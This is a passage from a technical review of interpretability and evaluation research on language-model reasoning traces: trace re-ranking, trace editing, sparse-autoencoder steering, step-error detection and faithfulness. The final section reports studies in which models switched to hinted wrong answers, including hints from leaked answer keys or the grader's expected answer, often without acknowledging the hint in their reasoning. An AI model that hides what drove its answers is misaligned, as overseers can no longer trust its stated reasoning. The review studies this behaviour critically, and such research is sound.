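The timing of reviewing may matter more than the amount. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) had Qwen3-8B write 100 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and scored every line for how strongly it reversed earlier work. On the 2024 problems, the first clear reversal typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, 4% to 5% of lines were reversals in correct traces, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones.

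These figures pool all the problems, although 100 traces per problem would be enough to compare traces of the same problem. They still show why a concept such as "repeatedly corrects earlier steps" is hard to interpret. The text-level autoencoder has no information about where in a trace a chunk comes from, so it can't distinguish a correction made early on from reasoning that breaks down near the end.

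*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reports that models verify individual steps 71% less in the lead-up to wrong answers, in contrast to studies that associate checking with failure. Its result is not directly comparable with the one by Feng and colleagues because the paper covers many kinds of problem, including loosely defined ones, and groups traces by correctness.

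### Choosing among 32 traces

Ki and colleagues tested whether their hand-designed features could improve a model's answers. They generated 32 traces per question, eight at each of four temperatures, and chose the trace with the highest value of a given feature. The table shows the percentage of AIME answers that were correct. Direct utility is the share of steps that lead to the final answer, and each of the other two features is the share of steps that GPT-4o labeled with that feature's name.

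| Model | Random choice | Direct utility | Result consolidation | Uncertainty management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 18.3 | 24.6 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
| Distill-Qwen 7B | 24.4 | 35.1 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.7 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.8 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 38.3 |

Choosing traces by direct utility raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by almost 11 points, and by nearly 8 even when there were only four traces to choose from. Choosing the trace with the most uncertainty management lowered the largest model's accuracy from 45.8% to 38.3%. On the school problems, most features were about as good as chance for choosing a trace.

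Ki and colleagues did not run this test on any concept from the autoencoders. They also picked features for the test by their effects in the regressions and tested them on the same questions, so the gains could be smaller on new questions.

Re-ranking also selects among finished traces without changing them. If eight of the 32 answers to a question are right, a good rule picks one of those eight. Choosing a trace whose answer matches the answer key would work better than using any feature, but matching the key doesn't cause good reasoning. The test shows that a feature tracks correctness within a question, which is stronger evidence than a pooled separation but is still a correlation.

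Some of the gain from direct utility may come just from avoiding unfinished traces, which presumably score zero. If 30% of the 7-billion-parameter model's traces were unfinished and wrong, spread evenly over the questions, choosing at random among the finished traces would raise accuracy from 24.4% to about 35%. Ki and colleagues could check this by adding that random choice as a baseline.

Feng and colleagues used the same kind of test with 64 traces per question. Choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice, more than choosing by length or review ratio did. They describe this as causal evidence because they changed only the selection rule. The test establishes that the rule improves the selected answers, but not that fewer abandoned attempts would make a given trace more likely to succeed.

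### Editing traces and letting the model continue

To test that, a researcher has to change the trace and see what the model does next. Feng and colleagues cut off 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each right after an abandoned attempt. They made two edited versions of each trace, one without the abandoned attempt and one with a short summary in its place. The model continued each version eight times. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

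| Model and attempt | Attempt kept | Attempt removed | Attempt summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing the abandoned attempt helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that abandoned attempts influence what the model tries next. For DeepSeek-R1, replacing the attempt with a summary worked almost as well as removing it, so the harm seems to come from the detailed text rather than from the information that an approach had failed.

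This is the most direct evidence so far that a property of the text affects the answer, but the experiment lacks an important control. All 240 traces ended in wrong answers, so each probably contained a mistake, and removing almost any stretch of such a trace gives the model another chance to avoid it. Removing an equally long productive stretch from the same traces would show how much of the gain comes from that extra chance. The edit also needs testing on traces that ended in right answers, where an abandoned attempt may have usefully ruled something out.

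*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports results for the smallest Distill-Qwen model when a single inserted word or token makes it continue reasoning once after it tries to stop. With "Wait", accuracy hardly changed on AIME, fell from 66.4% to 64.3% on grade-school problems, and rose from 77.2% to 78.6% on MATH-500. A special token trained for the purpose raised the grade-school figure to 75.7%, so further reasoning can help, but "Wait" did little to prompt it. Feng and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which suppressing "wait" shortened traces without lowering accuracy. The word itself therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy, at least in English, whatever its separation score.

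Oladri and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning directly by forcing the 7-billion-parameter model to stop thinking early. On 200 grade-school problems, the model needed no more than 256 tokens of thinking to reach at least 95% of the 74% accuracy it had without a limit. Habits that appeared in the traces after that point therefore can't have contributed much to the answers, although the model may still have done some calculation in its final response.

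### Prompting for a behavior

Several concepts from the multilingual study would be easy to test with instructions. A program could randomly choose whether to present each question with or without an instruction, such as to number the steps in Chinese or to translate a Telugu problem into English first. Random assignment would balance difficulty and topic between the two conditions. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would take about 900 traces per condition, which four answers to each of the 250 school problems would provide.

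An instruction can change more than the intended behavior. For example, asking for numbered steps might also make a trace shorter or better planned. Testing every concept for a difference between the two conditions would reveal these side effects. Carlson's framework could help with this, since it was built partly for randomized experiments in which the text is the outcome.

The effect of an instruction on accuracy may not have the same sign as the separation score. Mixing languages in Thai is associated with accuracy 36 points lower, but forcing the model to write only Thai might not help. Ki and colleagues cite a study by Qi and colleagues which found that controlling the language in which models think lowered their accuracy. A model might switch to English because it is struggling, and still do worse if it is prevented from switching.

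Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment came close to such a test. The natural next step would be to add the features to the instructions one at a time.

### Rewarding a behavior in training

Developers could also reward a behavior during training and check whether accuracy improves. He and colleagues did this with length, using two simple rewards:

$$r_{\text{short}} = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}, \qquad r_{\text{long}} = y + \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

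where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the length of the reasoning and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed. Rewarding short answers made Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning shorter, and accuracy improved on many questions that it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. With Qwen3-4B, the answers first became shorter while accuracy held up. Later they grew again, mainly because wrong answers became longer. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

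Rewarding long answers produced longer ones, but the extra text became increasingly repetitive later in training. Rewarding a concept from an autoencoder could cause a similar problem. A model rewarded for "a series of logical deductions and checks" could learn to write "therefore" and "let me verify" more often without checking anything.

He and colleagues then let the reward depend on the question. They split the model's answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half and rewarded shorter answers if the shorter half was more accurate, longer answers if the longer half was, and neither if the halves were equally accurate. This improved accuracy by up to 4 percentage points over ordinary training with correctness rewards, and Qwen3-4B used up to 37% fewer tokens than before training. A developer could reward a concept in the same way, only on questions where the traces that contain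 it are currently more accurate than those that don't.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* describes training that discourages unnecessary checking. In one AIME problem, the original model checked its work seven more times after first reaching the correct answer, 116. One trained version checked three more times, and another went straight to the final answer. The original model's seven checks could not have produced the answer, because it had already reached it. But an autoencoder that receives chunks without their positions would still associate those checks with correctness, because the trace ended correctly.

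## Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's own activations

Instructions and rewards usually change more than the behavior they target. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead edit its internal activations while it writes. An activation-level SAE breaks these activations down into features, each with its own direction, so a researcher can strengthen or weaken one feature and let the model continue, which is impossible with a text-level SAE.

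### Amplifying and suppressing features

To amplify feature $i$, researchers add its direction to the model's activations $x$ at one layer:

$$x' = x + \gamma\, f_i^{\max}\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's column in the decoder, $f_i^{\max}$ is its highest activation on a sample of text, and $\gamma$ is the strength. A strength of 2 adds twice that highest activation. Steering can also suppress a feature by multiplying its activation by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it completely.

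If steering along a direction changes the output, the direction affects the model, but its label may still be wrong. A large enough push in almost any direction will also disturb a model, so steering experiments need random features as a control. Chen, Plaat and van Stein use such a control in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* when they copy features from one run of a model into another.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on activations from the 13th layer of the 7-billion-parameter Distill-Qwen model, which Ki and colleagues also studied. They picked the three features with the highest total activation and weakened each by 10% to 100% while the model was reasoning. This made the model worse at writing mathematical notation and at putting its final answer in a box. Weakening one of the features also made the traces longer and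 more repetitive.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on overlapping features. However, the most active features may be ones the model needs for all kinds of text. The damage to formatting could also distort experiments that measure correctness. If a program looks for the answer in a box and the model stops putting it there, the program labels the trace 0 even if its reasoning is sound.

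### ReasonScore

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for features related to reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They first compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and found the words that were much more common in the traces. After removing words that are also common in books, they chose ten that express doubt, reflection or exploration.

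Their SAE had 65,536 features, trained on a billion tokens of activations from the 19th layer. They ranked the features by

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(\neg R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg R)}$$

where $\mu_i(R)$ is feature $i$'s average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and $\mu_i(\neg R)$ is its average activation everywhere else. Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation in that kind of text. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words. It is 1 if the feature is equally active near all of them and 0 if it is active near only one. With $\alpha = 0.7$, as in the study, a feature that is equally active near five of the words and inactive near the others keeps 78% of the first term.

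Galichin and colleagues read examples of text that activated each of the 200 highest-scoring features. They judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. When they amplified these 46 one at a time on MATH-500, nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point and eight lowered it by two to four points. The rest made little difference or caused a small drop.

They then tested the nine best features, and one that shortened the traces, on three problem sets. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by majority vote among four attempts, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in brackets. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

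| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| 61104, uncertainty | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| 4395, reflection | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| 3942, chosen for short traces | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |

Six of the features in the published table improved accuracy on all three sets. The largest gain was on AIME, from 16 to 20 correct answers out of 30. Even if steering had corrected four answers without spoiling any, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. The gains on MATH-500 are probably too high because Galichin and colleagues used the same problems to choose the features. They associate amplifying the features with longer reasoning, but the feature with the largest gain on AIME made the traces slightly shorter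 on all three sets.

They also checked whether the features exist in the base model, before reasoning training. They trained an SAE on the base model and continued its training on reasoning text, on the reasoning model, or on both. None of the 46 features had a close match in the original SAE, and only 4% had one after training on reasoning text alone. When the continued training used both, 51% to 60% had a match. This suggests that reasoning training created many of the features. But even those SAEs had no match for at least 40% of the features, and SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features, so a missing match is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

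### RISE and control over reflection

ReasonScore uses a list of words to find features. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose RISE, which trains its SAE on whole steps without such a list. They had the 1.5-billion-parameter Distill-Qwen model solve 500 competition problems, split the traces into short steps and recorded the model's activations at the break after each step. Their SAE has only 2,048 features.

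After training, GPT-5 labeled each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or something else. Zhang and colleagues averaged the directions of features that were active mostly during reflection. They adjusted the activations at the end of every step along this average direction $w$, scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w\,(w^{\top}h)$$

The product $w^{\top}h$ is the size of the reflection component in the activations $h$. An $\alpha$ of −1 removes that component, and an $\alpha$ of 1 doubles it. The table shows the number of reflection steps on AIME 2025.

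| Strength $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The number of reflection steps changes steadily with the steering strength, so the direction affects how often the model reflects. But removing the component leaves about four fifths of the reflection steps, so other parts of the activations must also produce reflection. Steering with the same direction also worked on science and logic questions not used in training. On GPQA Diamond, for example, it could raise the number of reflection steps from 53 to 63 or lower it to 45.

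Zhang and colleagues made these edits after the model's last layer, where the activations at the end of a step affect only the choice of the next token, so their experiment is equivalent to making words such as "Wait" more or less likely at the start of each step. The model then reflects more or less because of the words it has just written. This effect is causal, but it doesn't show that the features take part in the mathematical reasoning. Edits at a middle layer, like those by Galichin and colleagues, can affect later calculations directly.

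Zhang and colleagues also searched for the combination of features that most reduced the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. Adding the resulting direction cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while correct answers fell from seven out of 30 to six. Most of the reflection therefore seems to have contributed little to the answers, although 30 questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Reducing reflection didn't improve accuracy either, which is evidence against reading a negative separation score, like that of the Spanish "Wait" concept, as an estimate of how much reflection lowers accuracy.

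When they instead learned a separate mix of three confidence directions for each question, accuracy rose by up to 4.7 points and the model used 13.7% fewer tokens.

Uncertainty may explain why reflection and errors go together. *ReflCtrl* (2025) compares 50,456 pairs of consecutive steps and reports that the model's predictions are significantly more uncertain just before it reflects than before other steps. A classifier could also use the direction associated with reflection to help predict whether the answer would be correct. An unsure model is more likely both to write "Wait" and to be wrong, even if writing the word doesn't cause errors.

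### Predicting whether a step is correct

The methods so far look for reasoning habits. Other studies try to detect errors in individual steps, which would avoid giving every chunk the label of its whole trace. In *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting*, Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues (2025) examine how SAE features relate to logical inconsistencies, invented facts and arithmetic mistakes, and describe their work as an initial step.

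In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to isolate what each step adds to the ones before it. Suppose a trace establishes that Janet paid $1,300 for a brooch, and the next step calculates 10% of that. An ordinary embedding of this step represents Janet, the brooch and the amount again. Yang and colleagues give their decoder the question and all earlier steps, so the sparse features need to contain only what is new, such as the decision to take a percentage.

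The encoder is a small language model, initialized from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, that receives the earlier steps followed by the current one. Its final state becomes a sparse vector, which the decoder uses with the earlier steps to reconstruct the current step. A penalty on the size of the activations limits how much information the vector can contain. To check that the vector leaves out the background, Yang and colleagues decoded steps in the context of unrelated problems. Language models rated the results' independence from the original background at 4.9 to 5 out of 5.

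They then trained classifiers to predict from the features whether a step was correct. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Input to the classifier | Grade-school problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common label) | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| Token-level SAE, last token | 72.4 | 86.8 |
| Token-level SAE, whole step | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen version | 78.6 | 82.7 |
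| Step-level SAE, Llama version | 80.6 | 86.2 |

The step-level features did better on grade-school problems but not on MATH-500, where GPT-4o mini had supplied the correctness labels. Yang and colleagues also used the predictions to choose between answers, by sampling 16 solutions and giving more weight to those their classifier rated correct. On three sets of easier problems, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 points over an ordinary majority vote.

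They conclude that language models partly know whether a step is correct while generating it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because their encoder processes the finished step and could detect a mistake that the model had no sign of while writing. They also trained it largely on solutions written by other models and people. By the distinction made earlier, this is a text-level SAE, even though its encoder and decoder are language models. It could be a good replacement for LaBSE in the multilingual study, since it takes the context into account and has to preserve enough detail to rewrite the step, but it would first need training on all ten languages.

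### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, use the structure of the computation itself to predict errors. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Replace part of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder. This is a relative of the SAE that learns to produce a component's output from its input, instead of copying the input.
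2. For each reasoning step, build an attribution graph. Its points are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and its connections show how strongly each one influences others.
3. Summarize the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are and how densely they are connected.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

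The table compares CRV with the best of the simpler methods on each task, using AUC in percent, where 50 is no better than guessing. Output-based methods use the model's next-token probabilities. Activation-based methods use its internal activations without breaking them down into features.

| Method | Logic expressions | Arithmetic | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best output-based method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
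| Best activation-based method | 53.6 | 69.4 | 56.5 |
| CRV | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |

CRV is clearly ahead on all three, but it is far from reliable at detecting errors in problems written in ordinary language. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in grade-school problems, it would also flag 80% of the correct ones. None of the competing methods uses the wording of the step, so the comparison doesn't show that graphs contain more information about correctness than text does. For the grade-school problems, Zhao and colleagues had the larger Llama 3.3 70B judge the written solutions for correctness, then checked many of its labels by hand. The text must therefore contain a lot of information about correctness for a capable enough reader.

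The classifier also transfers poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.0 on the grade-school problems, below the best output-based method. Training on all three tasks together raised that score to 70.6. Zhao and colleagues infer that different kinds of mistakes leave different patterns in the graph.

Zhao and colleagues also corrected individual mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and regenerated the step, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by amplifying a feature that was too weak. These are only single cases, but they show that this method can find a possible internal cause of a particular mistake and remove it,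 which a text-level SAE cannot do. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for routine checking.

### Words that activate "reasoning" features

A feature that activates during reasoning may be responding only to the words that usually accompany reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

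They compared 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning with 1,000 ordinary texts, mostly from the web, and cut them all to 64 tokens. For each feature, they took its highest activation in every text and calculated Cohen's $d$:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,\mathrm{reasoning}} - \bar a_i^{\,\mathrm{ordinary}}}{s}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the two average activations and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the highest values as candidates. In their main experiments, the candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so these features did separate the two kinds of text.

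Ma and colleagues then found the words and short phrases that activated each candidate feature most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary texts. For example, they put three such words at the start, scattered them through the text, or used them to replace random words. If a feature represented reasoning, adding "wait" and "but" to a news story should hardly activate it.

Across configurations, inserting words made 45% to 90% of the candidates significantly more active. These figures are somewhat generous because they include effects as small as a $d$ of 0.2 and count only the most effective way of inserting words for each feature. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large effect ($d \geq 0.8$). In the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, inserted words activated 77 of 100 candidates on one dataset and 59 on the other, although Ma and colleagues had chosen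 the candidates by Cohen's $d$ instead of ReasonScore.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to guess what activated each feature and to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on the reasoning examples. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

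None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as false positives with high confidence. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

This standard is very strict, since a persistent search might find three exceptions for nearly any feature, even a feature for a simple topic such as dogs. Running the same search on features with well-established meanings would show how many of them meet it. A feature that responds to "wait" in a news story could still affect what the model does when it writes "wait" in a proof. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that features may mix verbal cues with aspects of reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their results do show that higher activation on reasoning text is not enough to identify a reasoning feature.

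They also steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidates at a strength of 2.

| Amplified feature | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

No feature improved accuracy, and two lowered it considerably. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. These results are compatible with the gains Galichin and colleagues report, because they first tested 46 features and continued with the ones that helped most.

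### Why sparsity favors fixed phrases

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might learn verbal cues. They model the activations during reasoning as a fixed cue, such as the one for "wait", plus a part that varies with the content:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is spread randomly over $k-1$ other directions. An SAE with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of its activations shrinks the value in each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets values smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

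Suppose both parts have a strength of 1, the varying part is spread over 100 directions, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. The cutoff is then 0.3, and the cue keeps 0.7 of its strength. The varying part is typically about 0.1 in each direction, well below the cutoff, so less than 0.3% of its squared size survives. The SAE therefore represents the word "wait" but loses almost everything about what the model is reconsidering.

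This model simplifies how SAEs train, but Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, the kind of rule that text-level SAEs for reasoning traces use. Embeddings also have fixed cues and varying content. For example, ten chunks that verify a calculation may all contain "let me check" but involve ten different calculations.

### An equivalent test for text-level concepts

The same test would work on the neurons in the multilingual study. For each of the 20 selected neurons, a researcher could find phrases that are unusually common in the chunks that activate it most, then insert them near the start of 100 chunks that don't activate it, in case LaBSE cuts off the end. A second version of each chunk would contain equally common phrases unrelated to the neuron. Phrases in Thai or Telugu would have to come from the traces, since translating the English concept name could miss the wording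 they use.

Besides these two insertions, two deletions would help to separate the phrase from the behavior. For a neuron named "verifies earlier calculations", the expected results of all four edits are:

| Edit | If the neuron detects the phrase | If it detects verification |
|---|---|---|
| Add "let me verify" where nothing is verified | Becomes active | Stays inactive |
| Add an unrelated phrase | Stays inactive | Stays inactive |
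| Remove "let me verify" but keep the check | Becomes inactive | Stays active |
| Keep "let me verify" but delete the check | Stays active | Becomes inactive |

Embedding a few thousand edited chunks would take little time. Running the test on neurons with obvious meanings too, such as one for problems about money, would show how often a good neuron fails it.

The language model that annotates the texts needs the same test, because the published separation scores probably come from its judgments and not from the neurons. If it marks a trace as containing verification just because "let me verify" was added, the score measures whether the phrase is present, and Ma and colleagues' objection applies even if the neuron is accurate.

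Failing the test matters less for a text-level concept than for a feature that supposedly represents internal reasoning. If traces containing "let me verify" are more often correct, that correlation holds even if the concept fails the test, and the researcher only has to rename the concept. The Chinese concept about numbering steps "first", "second", "finally" is already named after its wording, so its meaning would not change, but the Chinese concept about "logical deductions and checks" could lose most of its apparent meaning.

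### The dispute over usefulness

Peng and colleagues describe two large comparisons that also raise doubts about SAEs outside reasoning. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not outperform those that used the original activations of Gemma 2 9B, even with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, did better than the SAE. Instructions and fine-tuning also worked better than the SAE for steering a model towards a given concept.

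Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's copy of an activation contains less information than the original, so a classifier trained on the copy starts at a disadvantage. Yet Yang and colleagues' sparse vectors predicted correctness better than the dense vectors they were calculated from, at 78.6% compared with 72.3% for the Qwen version on grade-school problems. The sparse vectors can't contain more information than the dense ones, so they must make the information easier for a classifier to use.

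Peng and colleagues reply that SAEs are best at discovering unknown concepts, but this depends on whether the concept is an input to the task or its result. As an example of discovery, they cite a feature for "rabbit" that few researchers would have thought to look for in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found this feature active in a model that had just written the first line of a rhyming couplet. "Rabbit" was the last word of the second line, which showed that the model had already planned the rhyme.

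By this standard, several of the studies above use SAEs for a task that doesn't suit them. Galichin and colleagues start with ten chosen words, and Zhang and colleagues find their reflection direction from steps that GPT-5 has labeled as reflection. With such labels, a researcher can find a direction without an SAE by subtracting the average activation on other steps from the average on reflection steps. Comparing the SAE with that baseline is necessary to show that it contributes anything.

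Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovery, because once a concept has a name, researchers can label new texts with it and ignore the feature. This works for text-level concepts, but labeling texts can't confirm what a feature does inside the model. Claims about how a model reasons internally need steering experiments and tests like those by Ma and colleagues.

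### Choosing between the two approaches

| | Text-level SAE | Activation-level SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The written traces | The model's weights |
| Training data | One embedding per chunk | One set of activations per token or step |
| Causal tests | Change the prompt, the trace or the training | Also amplify or suppress features |
| Other models | Works on any model's traces | Tied to one model and usually one layer |

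In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, the interpretability company Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1. The model's weights are open, but most independent researchers would find it difficult to run, so Goodfire also published databases of text that activates the SAEs' features.

The amount of data used to train activation-level SAEs varies widely. Galichin and colleagues used a billion tokens, and Cheng and colleagues used 108 million for the reasoning mode alone. Zhang and colleagues needed only 500 solved problems because they recorded one set of activations per step. Testing an SAE after training takes little compute. Ma and colleagues spent about three hours on one GPU per configuration.

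Text-level SAEs are better for comparing models, since one autoencoder can process traces from all of them. A neuron then has the same meaning for every model, so differences in how often it is active are easy to interpret. Ki and colleagues lost this advantage because they trained a separate autoencoder for each model and language. An activation-level feature in one Distill-Qwen model has no automatic counterpart in another, so researchers have to match features by their directions or by the texts that activate them.

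The two approaches would work well together. Researchers could use a text-level SAE to find a promising concept and then steer the model to test it, since all four models in the multilingual study have open weights. The German repetition concept is a good candidate. Researchers would first find features that become active just before the 7-billion-parameter model starts repeating itself, then suppress them in half of its attempts at each question. In the other half, they would suppress equally active features unrelated to repetition. If the model repeated itself less but solved no more problems, repetition would probably be a symptom of being stuck. If it solved more, the loops themselves would be preventing correct answers.

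## What the text of a trace reveals about the model's reasoning

On AIME, accuracy is 38 points higher for Chinese texts that fit the concept about using deductions and checks to verify earlier calculations. A fidelity test can show whether the concept's name fits the texts, and scoring the concept on new questions can show whether it predicts correctness. Neither can show whether the model got its answers by checking, because the embedding model and the autoencoder receive only the finished text, and the correctness label depends only on the answer.

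Suppose two models write identical solutions to the problem about Lloyd's eggs, ending in the answer 294. One calculates each product as it writes, but the other reached 294 while processing the question and writes steps to fit. No method that uses only the text can tell them apart. Doing so requires either an experiment that changes the models' input or access to their internal activations.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the answer or includes steps that didn't affect it. Researchers use hints to test for omissions, and they cut or rewrite traces to test for steps that had no effect.

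### Hints that models follow without mentioning

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint. The trace did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, but the rate varied with the type of hint.

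| Source of the hint | Influenced cases | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer that the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so stronger models released since may behave differently.

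The percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgment is judged. Young also tried keyword matching, with three language models to judge the cases where no keyword matched. This method found acknowledgment in 82.6% of cases overall and in 97.3% of those with the professor hint. A trace that mentions the professor but justifies the answer on other grounds would pass the keyword match and might still fail the stricter test. The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young's hints were more explicit than those in the 2025 Anthropic study that the design comes from, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, compared with 39% in the earlier study.

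Some of the switches may also be coincidence. The sixth hint only moved the target answer to position A, without adding any text, and 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If equally many switched by chance when the hint was the model's own earlier answer, then the hint did not influence 186 of those 650 cases, and there was nothing to acknowledge in them. The acknowledgment rate among the rest would then be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

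Even so, the omissions are common enough to matter for text-level concepts. If a trace doesn't mention a hint, no neuron can represent it, and the procedure would associate the wrong answers with whatever else the traces have in common, such as a confident tone. The multilingual maths problems contain no planted hints, but a model could recall an answer from its training data and then write a derivation that leads to it.

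### Answering before the trace is finished

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how much of a trace a model needs. They used three Distill-Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on school problems and AIME in the ten languages of the multilingual study plus Japanese. They cut each trace at regular points and made the model answer immediately. If it was right before the answer had appeared in the text, they attributed this to latent reasoning, which is computation that takes place in the model's internal activations without being written out. Their score is

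$$\mathrm{LRS}=\int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr$$

where $a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model has a fraction $r$ of the trace, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct cases in which the answer has already appeared. If accuracy is 60% halfway through and the answer has appeared in a quarter of the correct cases, that point contributes 0.45.

| Language | School problems, 7B | School problems, 32B | AIME, 7B | AIME, 32B |
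|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Thai | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score cannot exceed accuracy, so the 7B model's low score for Swahili partly reflects how rarely it solves Swahili problems. Some ordinary last steps also count as latent reasoning. If Lloyd's trace is cut after "42 dollars a day", the model only has to multiply by 7, but a correct answer still counts in full.

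Answers given without any trace are better evidence of what the models can solve internally. In English, French and Chinese, about 20% of these answers were right on the school problems, so the models can solve some easy problems without written steps.

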